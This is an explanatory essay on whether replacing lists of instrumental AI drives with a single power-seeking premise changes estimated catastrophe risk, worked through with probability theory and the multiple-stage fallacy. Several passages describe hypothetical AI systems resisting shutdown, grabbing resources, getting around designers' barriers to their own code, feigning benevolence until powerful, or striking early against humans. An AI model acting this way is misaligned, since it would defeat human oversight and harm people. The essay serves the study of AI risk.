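# Does replacing separate AI drives with one power-seeking premise raise the estimated risk?

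## From lists of drives to one premise about power

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe for humanity usually include a claim about motivation, because something other than capability has to bring a machine into conflict with people. Early writers listed several drives, which are tendencies, such as self-protection or resource acquisition, that an AI system would have because they help with almost any goal. Many later writers replaced the list with a single claim, the power premise, which holds that some misaligned AI systems (roughly, systems that behave in unintended ways because their objectives are flawed) will seek power over people.

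The list of drives and the single premise about power draw on much the same reasoning about the same machines, but someone estimating the probability of catastrophe might give a different number depending on which version they work through. If the single premise does change the estimate, the new number could reflect a better argument or just uncertainty hidden inside one broad premise.

### The lists

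The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, wrote the list that later writers usually start from. The paper appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Its thesis is that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In the talk that went with the paper, which Omohundro (2009) published as *AGI-08 Talk*, the running example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The drives follow from that goal, plus enough intelligence to see what would serve it:

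- Self-improvement. A system that makes its own algorithms better will do better at its goal from then on. To change itself safely it first needs an accurate model of itself.
- Rationality. The system has reason to spell out its goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and to choose accordingly. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel.
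- Preserving the utility function. If someone altered the robot so that it also cared about checkers, it would play less chess.
- Protecting the measurement of utility. A robot that aims only at a high number in its win counter can simply raise the counter. One that aims at real wins has reason to keep the counter honest.
- Self-protection. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess.
- Acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal.

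Omohundro allowed for exceptions to at least one drive, the drive to preserve the utility function. A system might delete part of that function if storing it took too many resources, or it might add a preference for retribution and reveal it to deter rivals. These exceptions have no obvious bearing on whether the system would collect resources, so someone estimating a probability for each drive would have no particular reason to give them all the same one.

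In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the underlying idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. Bostrom was wary of the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves nearly everyone's ends. He claimed that the intermediate goals help for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, not that all agents always will.

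Bostrom's list has five items. The first is self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can go on working for its goal. The second is goal-content integrity, since an agent whose goals are changed will stop promoting its present ones. Bostrom thinks this matters more than survival for software that can copy itself or switch bodies. The third is cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions, though an agent with reliable expert advice may not need them. The fourth is technological perfection, the search for more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. The fifth is resource acquisition. Even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might use spare resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

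The two lists overlap but don't match. Omohundro lists rationality separately, while Bostrom includes it under cognitive enhancement and also lists technology, which Omohundro does not. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro regrouped his own material into four clusters (self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement), with goal preservation and self-copying both under self-protection. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses three headings. The lists describe nearly the same behaviour, so the number of drives already depended on how that behaviour was grouped well before anyone reduced the number to one.

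### The power premise

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) went part of the way towards a single premise. It presents a formal model of an agent that acts in several regions of a universe and can spend its resources in any of them. It defines resources broadly enough to include technology and the means of space travel, so several items on the older lists of drives become one quantity. Extra resources never narrow the agent's options, so it will tend to gather them, even from regions whose condition makes no difference to its goal, unless the goal gives it a specific reason not to.

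The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made power the explicit subject in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The fourth of his argument's six premises reads, in its short form, "some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways". The long form concerns deployed systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks which bring real power, such as hacking or scientific research. These systems also make plans, and their models of the world are good enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. The premise is that some of them will meet situations in which problems with their objectives lead them to seek power in ways nobody intended, and that the damage will be large (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars in total).

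Carlsmith loosely defines power as the kind of thing that is useful in a given setting to agents with many different goals. He uses Bostrom's five items as examples of the kinds of power a system might seek. Because these items now serve only as examples under the premise, nobody has to give each one its own probability.

Replacing separate drives with one premise about power is appealing partly because an author can then defend one claim about usefulness instead of five. Power is also useful for achieving objectives almost by definition.

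Power-seeking is more closely connected to the outcome Carlsmith fears, which is disempowerment, where nearly all humans permanently lose control over their future. A list of drives needs a further premise linking what an AI system seeks to harm to humans, since a robot could protect itself by keeping backups and hurt nobody. Power over people seems much closer to the feared outcome, because people who lose enough power are disempowered. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking with the case of an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to one town but not another during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm, but people can notice the fault and correct it because the system doesn't try to hold on to its position. Nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would actively work against the people trying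 to stop it, which is why Carlsmith regards power-seeking as the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe.

The change also made the argument depend on less theory. Omohundro's case relies on the idea that advanced systems will come to behave like maximisers of a utility function, and Carlsmith set out to avoid relying on it.

Other writers also adopted the language of power-seeking. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, group self-preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition as "power-seeking subgoals". They also note that these subgoals are varied and that the case for one may hold even if the case for another fails, a distinction that a single premise omits. Some work still relies on individual drives, such as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*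 (2025), which bases much of its case on self-preservation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence are too weak to support the power premise.

### Did anyone multiply the drives?

No one appears to have published a risk estimate that gave each drive a probability and multiplied the results. Comparing an older estimate of that kind with a newer one built on the power premise would be the best evidence on whether the merger changed people's estimates.

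*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, comes closest to estimating risk from a list of separate drives. It uses decision theory to assess each item on Bostrom's list. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. An act counts as convergent in a minimal sense if the agent, choosing among *n* acts, has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing it. Acts that preserve the agent's current desires pass this test. Gallow finds no general bias toward acts that promote survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, and concludes that we should not give better than even odds to the agent choosing them. Gallow does not multiply these results together, and they concern what an agent would choose in a given decision, not the probability of a catastrophe.

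Two other papers model the risk without assigning probabilities to separate drives. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) maps the combinations of events that could let an AI system seize control from humanity, but omits their probabilities because many are so uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies probabilities, but they are for stages such as the arrival of very advanced AI and its takeover.

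The "before" side of the comparison is therefore a reconstruction. Neither Bostrom nor Omohundro assigned a number to each item on his list and calculated a total. Someone could do this today with Bostrom's five items, but the result would reflect that person's own views more than what people believed in 2008 or 2012.

### Credences, "and", and "or"

The numbers in these estimates are credences, which are a person's own probabilities for claims. Two reasonable people can hold different credences for the same claim. A conditional probability, written P(B|A), is the probability that claim B is true if claim A is true.

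Suppose you have to reach a wedding by noon. Your first train must run on time (A), you must catch the connection (B), and you must find a taxi at the far end (C). You give the first train an 80% chance of being on time. If it is, you think you have a 90% chance of catching the connection, and if both of those go well, a 75% chance of finding a taxi. The chain rule gives the probability that all three happen:

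P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54

The middle factor, which is easy to get wrong, is the chance of catching the connection *given* a punctual first train. Your overall chance of catching it is lower. If a late first train would leave you with only a 10% chance, the overall figure is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. Using 0.74 instead of 0.9 in the product would wrongly lower the answer from 54% to about 44%. The rule does not require the steps to be independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out in applying it to AI catastrophe. The conditional factors account for any dependence. Carlsmith's argument has this form, and his probability for the power premise assumes that the three premises before it are true.

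The train plan is conjunctive, meaning that every step has to succeed. In a disjunctive argument, any one of several routes is enough. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a cousin will drive you if the train plan fails. Your chance of reaching the wedding is then 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.5, or 77%. Adding a required step can never raise the total, and adding an alternative route can never lower it. Engineers use both structures in fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a system failure back to its causes through AND gates and OR gates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discusses fault trees among the methods for analysing catastrophic AI risk.

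Neither of the original lists specifies whether one drive is enough to cause harm or all of them are needed. Omohundro's examples suggest that one can be enough. In his 2013 account, self-protection alone turns the chess robot into a killer, and the desire for more computing power and chess lessons is enough to make it break into computers and rob banks. Multiplying the probabilities of the drives together assumes that all of them are needed.

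But suppose someone does read the list as a conjunction, and replaces it with a single premise that is true exactly when all five items are true. By the chain rule, the five conditional probabilities multiply to the probability of the single premise, so a person with consistent credences gets the same answer either way. Carlsmith nevertheless warned that the conclusion of a many-step argument may be "problematically sensitive to the number of premises", and added that using very few premises can hide how many things have to be true at once.

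## What merging premises does to the logic of the argument

If someone's credences are consistent, redescribing the same possibilities can't change their probability of catastrophe. This holds for any redescription, including a merged premise that stands for all five of Bostrom's drives. The proof needs only the three rules for probabilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). No probability is below zero, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Let A and B be two claims that are true in exactly the same circumstances. A and not-B can never be true together, and one of them always is, so P(A) + P(not-B) = 1. But P(B) + P(not-B) = 1 too, so P(A) and P(B) are equal.

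The power premise is not an exact paraphrase of any list of drives, so this proof alone doesn't settle the matter. The probability of catastrophe still stays put, though. Take any premise M you like. Catastrophe happens either with M true or with M false, which gives

P(catastrophe) = P(M) × P(catastrophe|M) + P(not-M) × P(catastrophe|not-M).

The choice of M doesn't change the total probability of catastrophe, only how it is split between the two terms. A conjunctive argument like Carlsmith's calculates only the first term. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 3% chance that catastrophe happens and all of Bostrom's drives occur, and an 8% chance that catastrophe happens and AI systems seek power. From the same beliefs, an argument from the full list yields 3% and an argument from the power premise yields 8%, because the two arguments calculate the probabilities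 of different events.

Merging premises can legitimately change the probability of the premise itself, provided the new premise is true in different circumstances from the old ones. Whether the probability rises or falls depends on how the argument combined the old premises.

### Four drives at 0.8

Suppose a list contains four drives (self-protection, goal preservation, resource acquisition and self-improvement) and someone gives each a probability of 0.8. Suppose also that the drives are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the others. If the argument needs all four drives, the probability that it has the drives it needs is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If it needs only one, that probability is 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 0.998. If the drives are not independent, and AI systems have either all four or none, the probability is 0.8 in both cases.

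If one premise replaces the four drives and is also given 0.8, the new figure is nearly double the earlier 0.41, well below the 0.998, and equal to the 0.8. So knowing that four premises have become one isn't enough to tell whether the estimate rose, fell or stayed the same.

The drives are unlikely to be independent, because Omohundro derives them from a common source. He argues that most goals require physical and computational resources, so a system that maximises expected utility will develop subgoals concerned with them. If advanced AI systems turn out not to maximise anything, most of the drives become doubtful at once. But an objection to one drive may not apply to the others. For example, Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib, who doubts the drive to self-improvement because an AI system might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor and so have reason not to improve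 itself. That objection doesn't count against the drive to self-protection.

Something in between seems more realistic. Suppose there is an 8 in 9 chance that advanced systems pursue goals as Omohundro's reasoning requires. If they do, each drive has a 0.9 chance of occurring, independently of the others. If they don't, none occurs. Each drive still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the probability of all four is now 0.58 and the probability of at least one is 0.89. The shared cause has moved both figures towards 0.8. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, regard independence as an inductive assumption, which means it doesn't follow from logic and has to be argued for from facts about the world.

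### A more probable premise, a less probable bridge

Merging premises can help an argument by replacing stronger claims with a weaker one. A claim is logically weaker than another if it follows from the other but the other doesn't follow from it. For example, "she owns a vehicle" is weaker than "she owns a van". The weaker claim is true whenever the stronger one is, so it is at least as probable. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish a weaker version of Omohundro's thesis from a stronger one. They find strong evidence for the weaker version, that AI systems could have the drives, and less evidence for the stronger version, that AI systems very likely would have them.

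If each drive on a list leads to power-seeking, the power premise is logically weaker than every claim on that list. It is true if self-protection leads a system to seek power, or if the desire for resources does. Its probability is therefore at least as high as the probability that at least one drive occurs. Someone who thinks the four drives are independent and gives each a probability of 0.8 must give the power premise at least 0.998, so 0.8 would be too low. The premise could be true even if every drive were absent because, as Bales and colleagues mention, people might deliberately give an AI system the goal of seeking power. Someone arguing that AI poses a risk can thus concede Salib's point about self-improvement and keep the premise.

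This reasoning holds only if having a drive entails seeking power. A robot that only keeps backups of itself has a drive to self-protection but no power over anybody. Carlsmith's premise also requires enormous damage, and Thorstad distinguishes stronger readings of the power premise that require more than ordinary drives provide. When a drive can occur without power-seeking, the power premise isn't logically weaker than the claim about that drive, and it may well be less probable.

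Merging the premises also makes the bridge premise, which says that what an AI system seeks will lead it to harm humans, harder to support. A weaker first premise covers more cases, and some of the added ones may be harmless.

Suppose you give 0.6 to the strong premise that some AI systems will try to take resources people depend on, and you think catastrophe has a 0.6 chance of following if it is true. The product is 0.36. You then switch to a weaker premise, that some AI systems will seek influence of some kind over people, and give that 0.9. The extra 0.3 consists of futures in which systems seek influence but don't try to take those resources. If catastrophe never follows in those futures, the bridge premise, which is the chance of catastrophe if the weaker premise is true, drops to 0.4, and the product is still 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

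If catastrophe follows in a third of the extra futures, they add 0.1 and the product rises to 0.46. That increase is legitimate because the argument now includes a source of danger that the strong premise excluded, although your overall probability of catastrophe should have included it all along. Raising the first premise to 0.9 and leaving the bridge at 0.6 gives 0.54, which is correct only if the added futures are as dangerous as the original ones.

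Merging can also have the opposite effect. Power over people is closer to disempowerment than, say, a preference for efficient algorithms is, so replacing a drive like that with the power premise may lower the credence in the first premise and raise the credence in the bridge premise. Either way, the estimated risk depends on both credences, so if merging raises the first from 0.6 to 0.9, that alone doesn't show whether the risk has gone up.

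### What the premises guarantee

An argument with one premise naturally seems safer than an argument with four, and a theorem supports this intuition. In a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) is at most the sum of the improbabilities of the premises. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of each premise's chance of being false. Patrick Suppes first proved the theorem in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the philosopher Ernest Adams built a wider theory around it of how much doubt can pass from an argument's premises to its conclusion.

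Four premises at 0.8 each have an improbability of 0.2. These sum to 0.8, so together the premises guarantee only that the conclusion's probability is at least 0.2, whereas a single premise at 0.8 guarantees at least 0.8. If the argument needs five premises at 0.8, one for each item on Bostrom's list, the improbabilities sum to 1 and the guaranteed minimum is 0.

The probability that all four drives occur together can be as low as these floors. Suppose there are five equally likely futures. Each of the first four lacks exactly one drive, a different one each time, and the fifth has all four. Each drive occurs in four of the five futures, so its probability is 0.8, but the probability that all four occur together is only 0.2.

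Adams also has a refined version of the bound for arguments that can survive the loss of a premise. It multiplies each premise's improbability by a weight, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes it and whose removal would break the argument. (The argument must survive if any member of the group is kept.) The table applies this bound to four drives, each with a probability of 0.8, and also shows the results for independent drives and for drives that always occur together. If the argument needs every drive, removing one breaks it, so each weight is 1. If any one drive is enough, you would have to remove all four, so each weight is ¼. The total improbability is then 4 × ¼ × 0.2, or 0.2, and the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability rises to 0.8.

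| Drives the argument needs | Guaranteed probability | If independent | If always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Any three | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Any two | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Any one | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

Adams and Levine think that when people reason from many uncertain premises, the premises usually have some redundancy of this sort. In their example, 629 of 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats. It seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are, since that would still be true if a good many answers were wrong, whereas a single wrong answer could make the exact figure of 629 false. An argument from AI drives is similarly resilient if any one drive is enough for the conclusion, even if it lists as many drives as an argument that needs them all.

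But a better guarantee doesn't mean a higher probability, because the guarantee is only the minimum you can be sure of without knowing how the premises depend on one another. In the table, the actual probability is often far above it. Suppose the merged premise means simply that all four drives occur. Anyone who gives 0.8 to each drive and 0.8 to the merged premise must then believe that the drives always occur together, since the figures are otherwise inconsistent. That may be a reasonable view, but the merged wording doesn't mention it. Someone who thinks the drives are independent has to give the merged premise 0.41, and the guarantee is then only 0.41. The guarantee rises above 0.2 because giving a credence to the merged premise settles a question about dependence that the four separate credences left open, not because there are fewer premises.

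The more drives an argument needs, the less their individual probabilities determine the probability that all of them occur. If an argument needs two drives, each with probability 0.8, the probability that both occur is between 0.6 and 0.8. With four such drives, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter analyse a similar widening in extended versions of standard argument forms, where adding premises makes the conclusion less precise. The wider range doesn't imply that the probability of all four drives occurring is low.

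Asking for conditional probabilities removes the range without merging any premises. If your credence is 0.8 in the first drive and 0.8 in each later drive *given* the earlier ones, the chain rule gives a single value, 0.41. Adams and Levine set conditional claims aside in their paper because, with such premises, the bound on the conclusion can be a product of probabilities instead of a sum of improbabilities. Carlsmith's premises have conditional credences, so Adams's worst case of 0.2 doesn't apply to a sequence like his.

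### All the drives, or any one?

The four-drive example gives anything from 0.41, if all four drives are needed, to 0.998, if any one is enough, so it matters a lot which the early writers meant. Omohundro's 2013 examples suggest that one drive can be enough, and so do most of the other early texts.

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro argues for each drive separately and describes problems that several of them cause. The drive to self-improvement leads a system to work around any barriers its designers put between it and its own code. A system that needs resources has no built-in concern for the people it hurts in getting them. Neither problem depends on the other. Some of the drives also seem unnecessary for a disaster. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Efficiency leads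 to data compression and better algorithms, among other things, and creativity leads to new concepts and devices. He expected the drives to produce both desirable and undesirable behaviour, and a system that grabs resources could be dangerous even if it isn't creative.

In 2013 Omohundro wrote that the "net effect of all these drives" would probably be quite negative unless designers added prosocial terms to the system's utility function. The combined effect could be negative without every drive being necessary for the harm, so this remark doesn't establish that the drives are jointly necessary, though it might suggest that reading.

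Bostrom closes his 2012 paper with two reasons why an agent that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi might endanger people. It would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself and its goals. He notes in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources, so either reason would be enough on its own.

Other work derives conflict from a single drive. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) rely on little more than competition for the resources humans need to live. They argue that human survival would be unlikely if superintelligent systems harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for other purposes. Resource acquisition is also enough to produce conflict in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses *The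 Basic AI Drives* to support an argument based entirely on self-protection. It argues that a competent agent with a harmless goal becomes dangerous once it recognises that humans could override it and that removing this threat would make its goal more secure. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) comes closest to stating the general rule that the dangerous result can remain even if critics refute one proposed drive.

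One drive can also make another more dangerous, which requiring "all" of the drives or "any one" of them doesn't quite capture. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that an unsafe system might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, since being destroyed would prevent it from working toward its goals. Here self-protection keeps the system running long enough for resource acquisition to cause harm. Resource acquisition might be sufficient for harm on its own and still be much more dangerous when combined with self-protection.

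An objection to a single drive matters much more if the argument needs all four drives than if it needs only one. Suppose Salib is entirely right, and the probability of a drive to self-improvement is zero. If the argument needs all four, it fails. If any one is enough and the drives are independent, the probability of at least one drive falls only from 0.998 to 0.992. On this second reading, an objection to the drives' shared source is far more damaging than an objection to one drive, because it lowers the probability of every drive at once. Bales and colleagues report such an objection from Ben Goertzel, who suspects that the thesis of instrumental convergence seems plausible only because people tend to think of machines as human.

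An early reply to Omohundro complicates the "any one" reading in another way. Carl Shulman, whose comments had already led to additions to Omohundro's paper, asked when a drive would actually bring an AI system into conflict with people. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, answers that it depends on what the system expects from cooperating compared with what it expects from aggression, with the possibility of failure included. Write S for the value to the system of successful aggression, F for the value of failure, C for the value of cooperation and p for the chance of success. Aggression pays only if

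p × S + (1 − p) × F > C.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the system, failure 0 and cooperation 60. Aggression is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above 60%. A system with a 90% chance would attack and probably win. If its chance were 50%, it would do better by cooperating, so the danger would fall to zero. Shulman's main point against applying Omohundro's analysis to AI systems that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity is that a lower chance of success also weakens the motive to try. Shulman suggests that if people can't build reliably safe systems, they might build ones whose demands are easy to satisfy, or make credible commitments that narrow the gap between the value of cooperation and the value of success. With cooperation worth 95, the system would need a better than 95% chance of success to prefer aggression.

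Much the same condition appears in more pessimistic work. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade only as long as trade brings in more than force would. Bostrom warns that an agent which cooperates for instrumental reasons would turn on humanity as soon as it expected to do better that way, though he allows that competitors of similar power could complicate the agent's reasons. All three disagree with Shulman mainly about how often powerful systems would meet the condition. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also models how humans respond. If confrontation is at least as good for the AI system as cooperation, and both sides know it, the only equilibrium in the model is one in which humans try to shut the system down and it fights. The paper also notes that a system which expects an imminent shutdown has more to gain from striking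 early, so the drive to self-protection can itself help satisfy Shulman's condition.

The condition that aggression is advantageous belongs to the bridge premise and applies whichever drive is at work, so its probability should be counted only once. Suppose each of four independent drives has a probability of 0.8, any one is enough to provide a motive, and there is a 0.3 chance that aggression is advantageous. The probability that a system has a motive and acting on it is advantageous is then 0.998 × 0.3, or about 0.30. Treating the drives as four separate routes, each with its own independent 0.3, would give each route a probability of 0.24 and at least one of them a probability of 0.67. A single power premise at 0.8 gives 0.24, as long as it covers only the motive and leaves whether aggression is advantageous to the bridge premise.

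## Why more steps tend to produce a lower number

Someone with consistent credences gets the same risk of catastrophe however they divide up the premises. But few people's credences are consistent, and some writers on AI risk think that the more steps people multiply, the further their answer tends to fall below what they ought to believe. If so, merging a list of required drives into one premise would raise the estimate simply because there would be fewer steps to multiply.

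The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy in a Facebook post of March 2016. He describes people listing the stages an event has to pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. He says this usually goes wrong in three ways. People estimate each stage's probability as things stand today, when they should assume that every earlier stage has already happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list can bring the apparent probability of anything close to zero. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

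He used to call the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, and people who have learned to avoid it may find an estimate that multiplies many probabilities especially persuasive.

### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In an August 2015 article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Trump would have to survive a crowded early field, survive a period of heightened scrutiny, get through Iowa and New Hampshire (the first states to vote), stay in the race as other candidates dropped out, accumulate enough delegates, and win at the party convention. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%, or roughly 2%.

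By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures gave him a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages, or 25% overall. Yudkowsky infers that the market price reflected roughly a 90% chance of getting the delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention.

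Trump's nomination is weak evidence against the original 2% forecast, because events that unlikely do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky allows that a low starting figure might not have been crazy. The gap between 25% and 74% is more informative because it concerns only the last two stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. Silver should have pictured a candidate who had already beaten most of his rivals, and asked what the world would have to be like for that to happen.

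Silver's own explanation was broader. According to *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016), Silver said that he had "acted like a pundit" instead of building a real statistical model, and that his starting probability should have been 10 to 12%. Wang, who also analyses elections, agreed about the missing model and thought the data had pointed clearly towards Trump for a long time. So some of the error came from neglecting evidence, which could have happened without any stages.

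Silver's revised figure also shows how sensitive a six-stage product is. To get 11% from six equal stages, each needs a probability of about 69%. Raising all six from 50% to 69% multiplies the total by about seven, though each change seems modest on its own. Silver had raised his estimate to 12 or 13% by early January, before any state had voted, as Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune*.

### The pull towards the middle

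In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the criticism to Carlsmith's argument. He argues that if you break an argument into *n* steps and try to look reasonably uncertain about each, your answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the steps are about. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.5%.

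Carlsmith had offered both three-step and six-step versions of his argument, and estimated the risk at 5%. Soares pointed out that this lies between the two figures and close to their geometric mean (the square root of their product, about 4.4%). He worried that the estimate came mostly from the format. The match is suggestive, but it could easily be a coincidence. Six estimates averaging about 61% also give 5%, and someone might have good reasons for each.

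The table shows how quickly the total falls with more steps. Its last column gives the probability each step would need for the total to reach 50%.

| Steps | Total at 50% each | Total at 80% each | Needed at each step for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 79% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 93% |

Someone who thinks a ten-step event is as likely as not has to give each step about 93%. Yudkowsky thinks this is most uncomfortable for people who have read about overconfidence. They know that events people call 90% likely tend to happen less than 90% of the time, so they lower their figures. He asks how overconfident 90% and 80% for Trump's last two stages would have sounded without a market to support them. But caution about each step leads to an overall estimate that is far from cautious, because a forecaster who refuses to go above 80% on any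 of ten steps ends up at least 89% sure that the event won't happen.

As a remedy, Soares argues that if you condition properly on the early steps, your probabilities for the later ones should be so close to 1 that splitting the claim further would not lower the total much.

Carlsmith does not accept this for every argument. In his reply to Soares, he gives the example of predicting that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks it is right to estimate the parts of this prediction more or less separately and accept the tiny product. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe also contains a few claims that reasonable people can doubt separately: that advanced AI will arrive by 2070, that making it safe is a hard problem, and that people will fail at it and die as a result. He considers three steps close to the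 minimum, and so too few to count as padding. Soares agrees that some arguments are conjunctive, but still thinks Carlsmith's numbers are far too low.

Merging the steps doesn't remove the tendency to choose middling probabilities. A middling answer to one broad question may be as much a product of habit as several middling answers to narrow ones. Suppose an argument needs all five of Bostrom's drives, and that the drives are independent and each has a probability of 50%. The probability of all five is then about 3%, so someone who merges them into one premise and assigns it 50% gives an estimate 16 times too high. If the drives instead always occur together, 50% is correct and the 3% from multiplying is wrong.

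If any one drive is enough for harm, the same habit of assigning middling probabilities makes a longer list produce a higher risk estimate. Five independent drives at 50% each give a 97% chance of at least one, so merging them into a single power-seeking premise at 50% would lower the estimate.

### Updating on things that haven't happened

Middling estimates would lower the final number less if people raised their estimates as they worked through the steps. Failing to do this is the first of three faults Yudkowsky identifies.

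Suppose a candidate has to win four contests in a row. You think there is a 30% chance that this candidate is an exceptional campaigner. An exceptional campaigner wins each contest with probability 0.9 and an ordinary one with probability 0.2, and once you know which sort of candidate you are dealing with, the contests are independent. Before any of them takes place, your probability for each contest is

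0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

Each win makes it more likely that the candidate is exceptional, which raises the chance of the next win. Raising 0.41 to the fourth power ignores this, so the result, 2.8%, is far too low. After one win, the probability that the candidate is exceptional is 0.27/0.41, or 66%. The chance of winning the second contest is then 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.2, which is also about 66%. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

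| Contest | Chance the candidate is exceptional, given earlier wins | Chance of winning, given earlier wins | Chance of winning every contest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% | 27% |
| 3 | 90% | 83% | 22% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 19.8% |

The correct answer is 19.8%, seven times the naive one. The last two contests hardly reduce the probability, because a candidate who has won twice is almost certainly exceptional. Similarly, if several drives have a common source, the probability that all of them occur is higher than the naive estimate.

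In practice, people probably adjust for the earlier steps, but not by enough. Yudkowsky thinks this happens even to people who know they should condition, because imagining a surprise changes your mind less than experiencing one. Suppose you know that earlier wins matter, but move each later figure only halfway from 0.41 to its correct value. You would use roughly 0.41, 0.54, 0.62 and 0.65, and your total would be 8.8%. Every estimate would be conditional, but the total would still be less than half the correct figure.

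Carlsmith suggests making the hidden factor explicit. If Trump's skill as a campaigner drives his chances, a good argument includes that skill as a premise with its own probability, and adds a second branch for the worlds in which he wins without it. Forecasters then don't have to imagine being surprised three times in a row. In the example, the branch where he is an exceptional campaigner contributes 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or 19.7%, and the branch where he is an ordinary one contributes 0.7 × 0.2⁴, or 0.1%.

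For AI risk, Carlsmith's candidates for such a factor include a fast and concentrated jump in AI capabilities, general incompetence in how civilisation responds, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. He also notes that some steps don't seem connected in the world itself. For example, the difficulty of aligning an AI system has no obvious bearing on when such systems arrive. The two are connected mainly through people who make claims about both, since learning that Yudkowsky was right about one would be a reason to trust him on the other.

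Carlsmith's power-seeking premise already includes a trillion dollars of damage, and his next premise says that this will grow into disempowerment. Soares argues that few systems could do that much damage without also being able to disempower humanity. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking of revising his credence in the later premise to allow for more correlation between the two. This correction would raise his total risk estimate without raising the probability he assigns to AI systems seeking power.

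An earlier step can also make a later one less likely, in which case proper conditioning lowers the estimate. In the same exchange, Carlsmith imagines an AI system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone gets it under control. He expects a worldwide backlash, with bans on research and intense international coordination. If so, a large but incomplete attempt at seizing power makes a later, complete one less likely. Suppose two steps each look 50% likely in advance, but the first, if it happens, cuts the chance of the second to 20%. The probability of both is then 10%, whereas multiplying the unconditional figures gives 25%.

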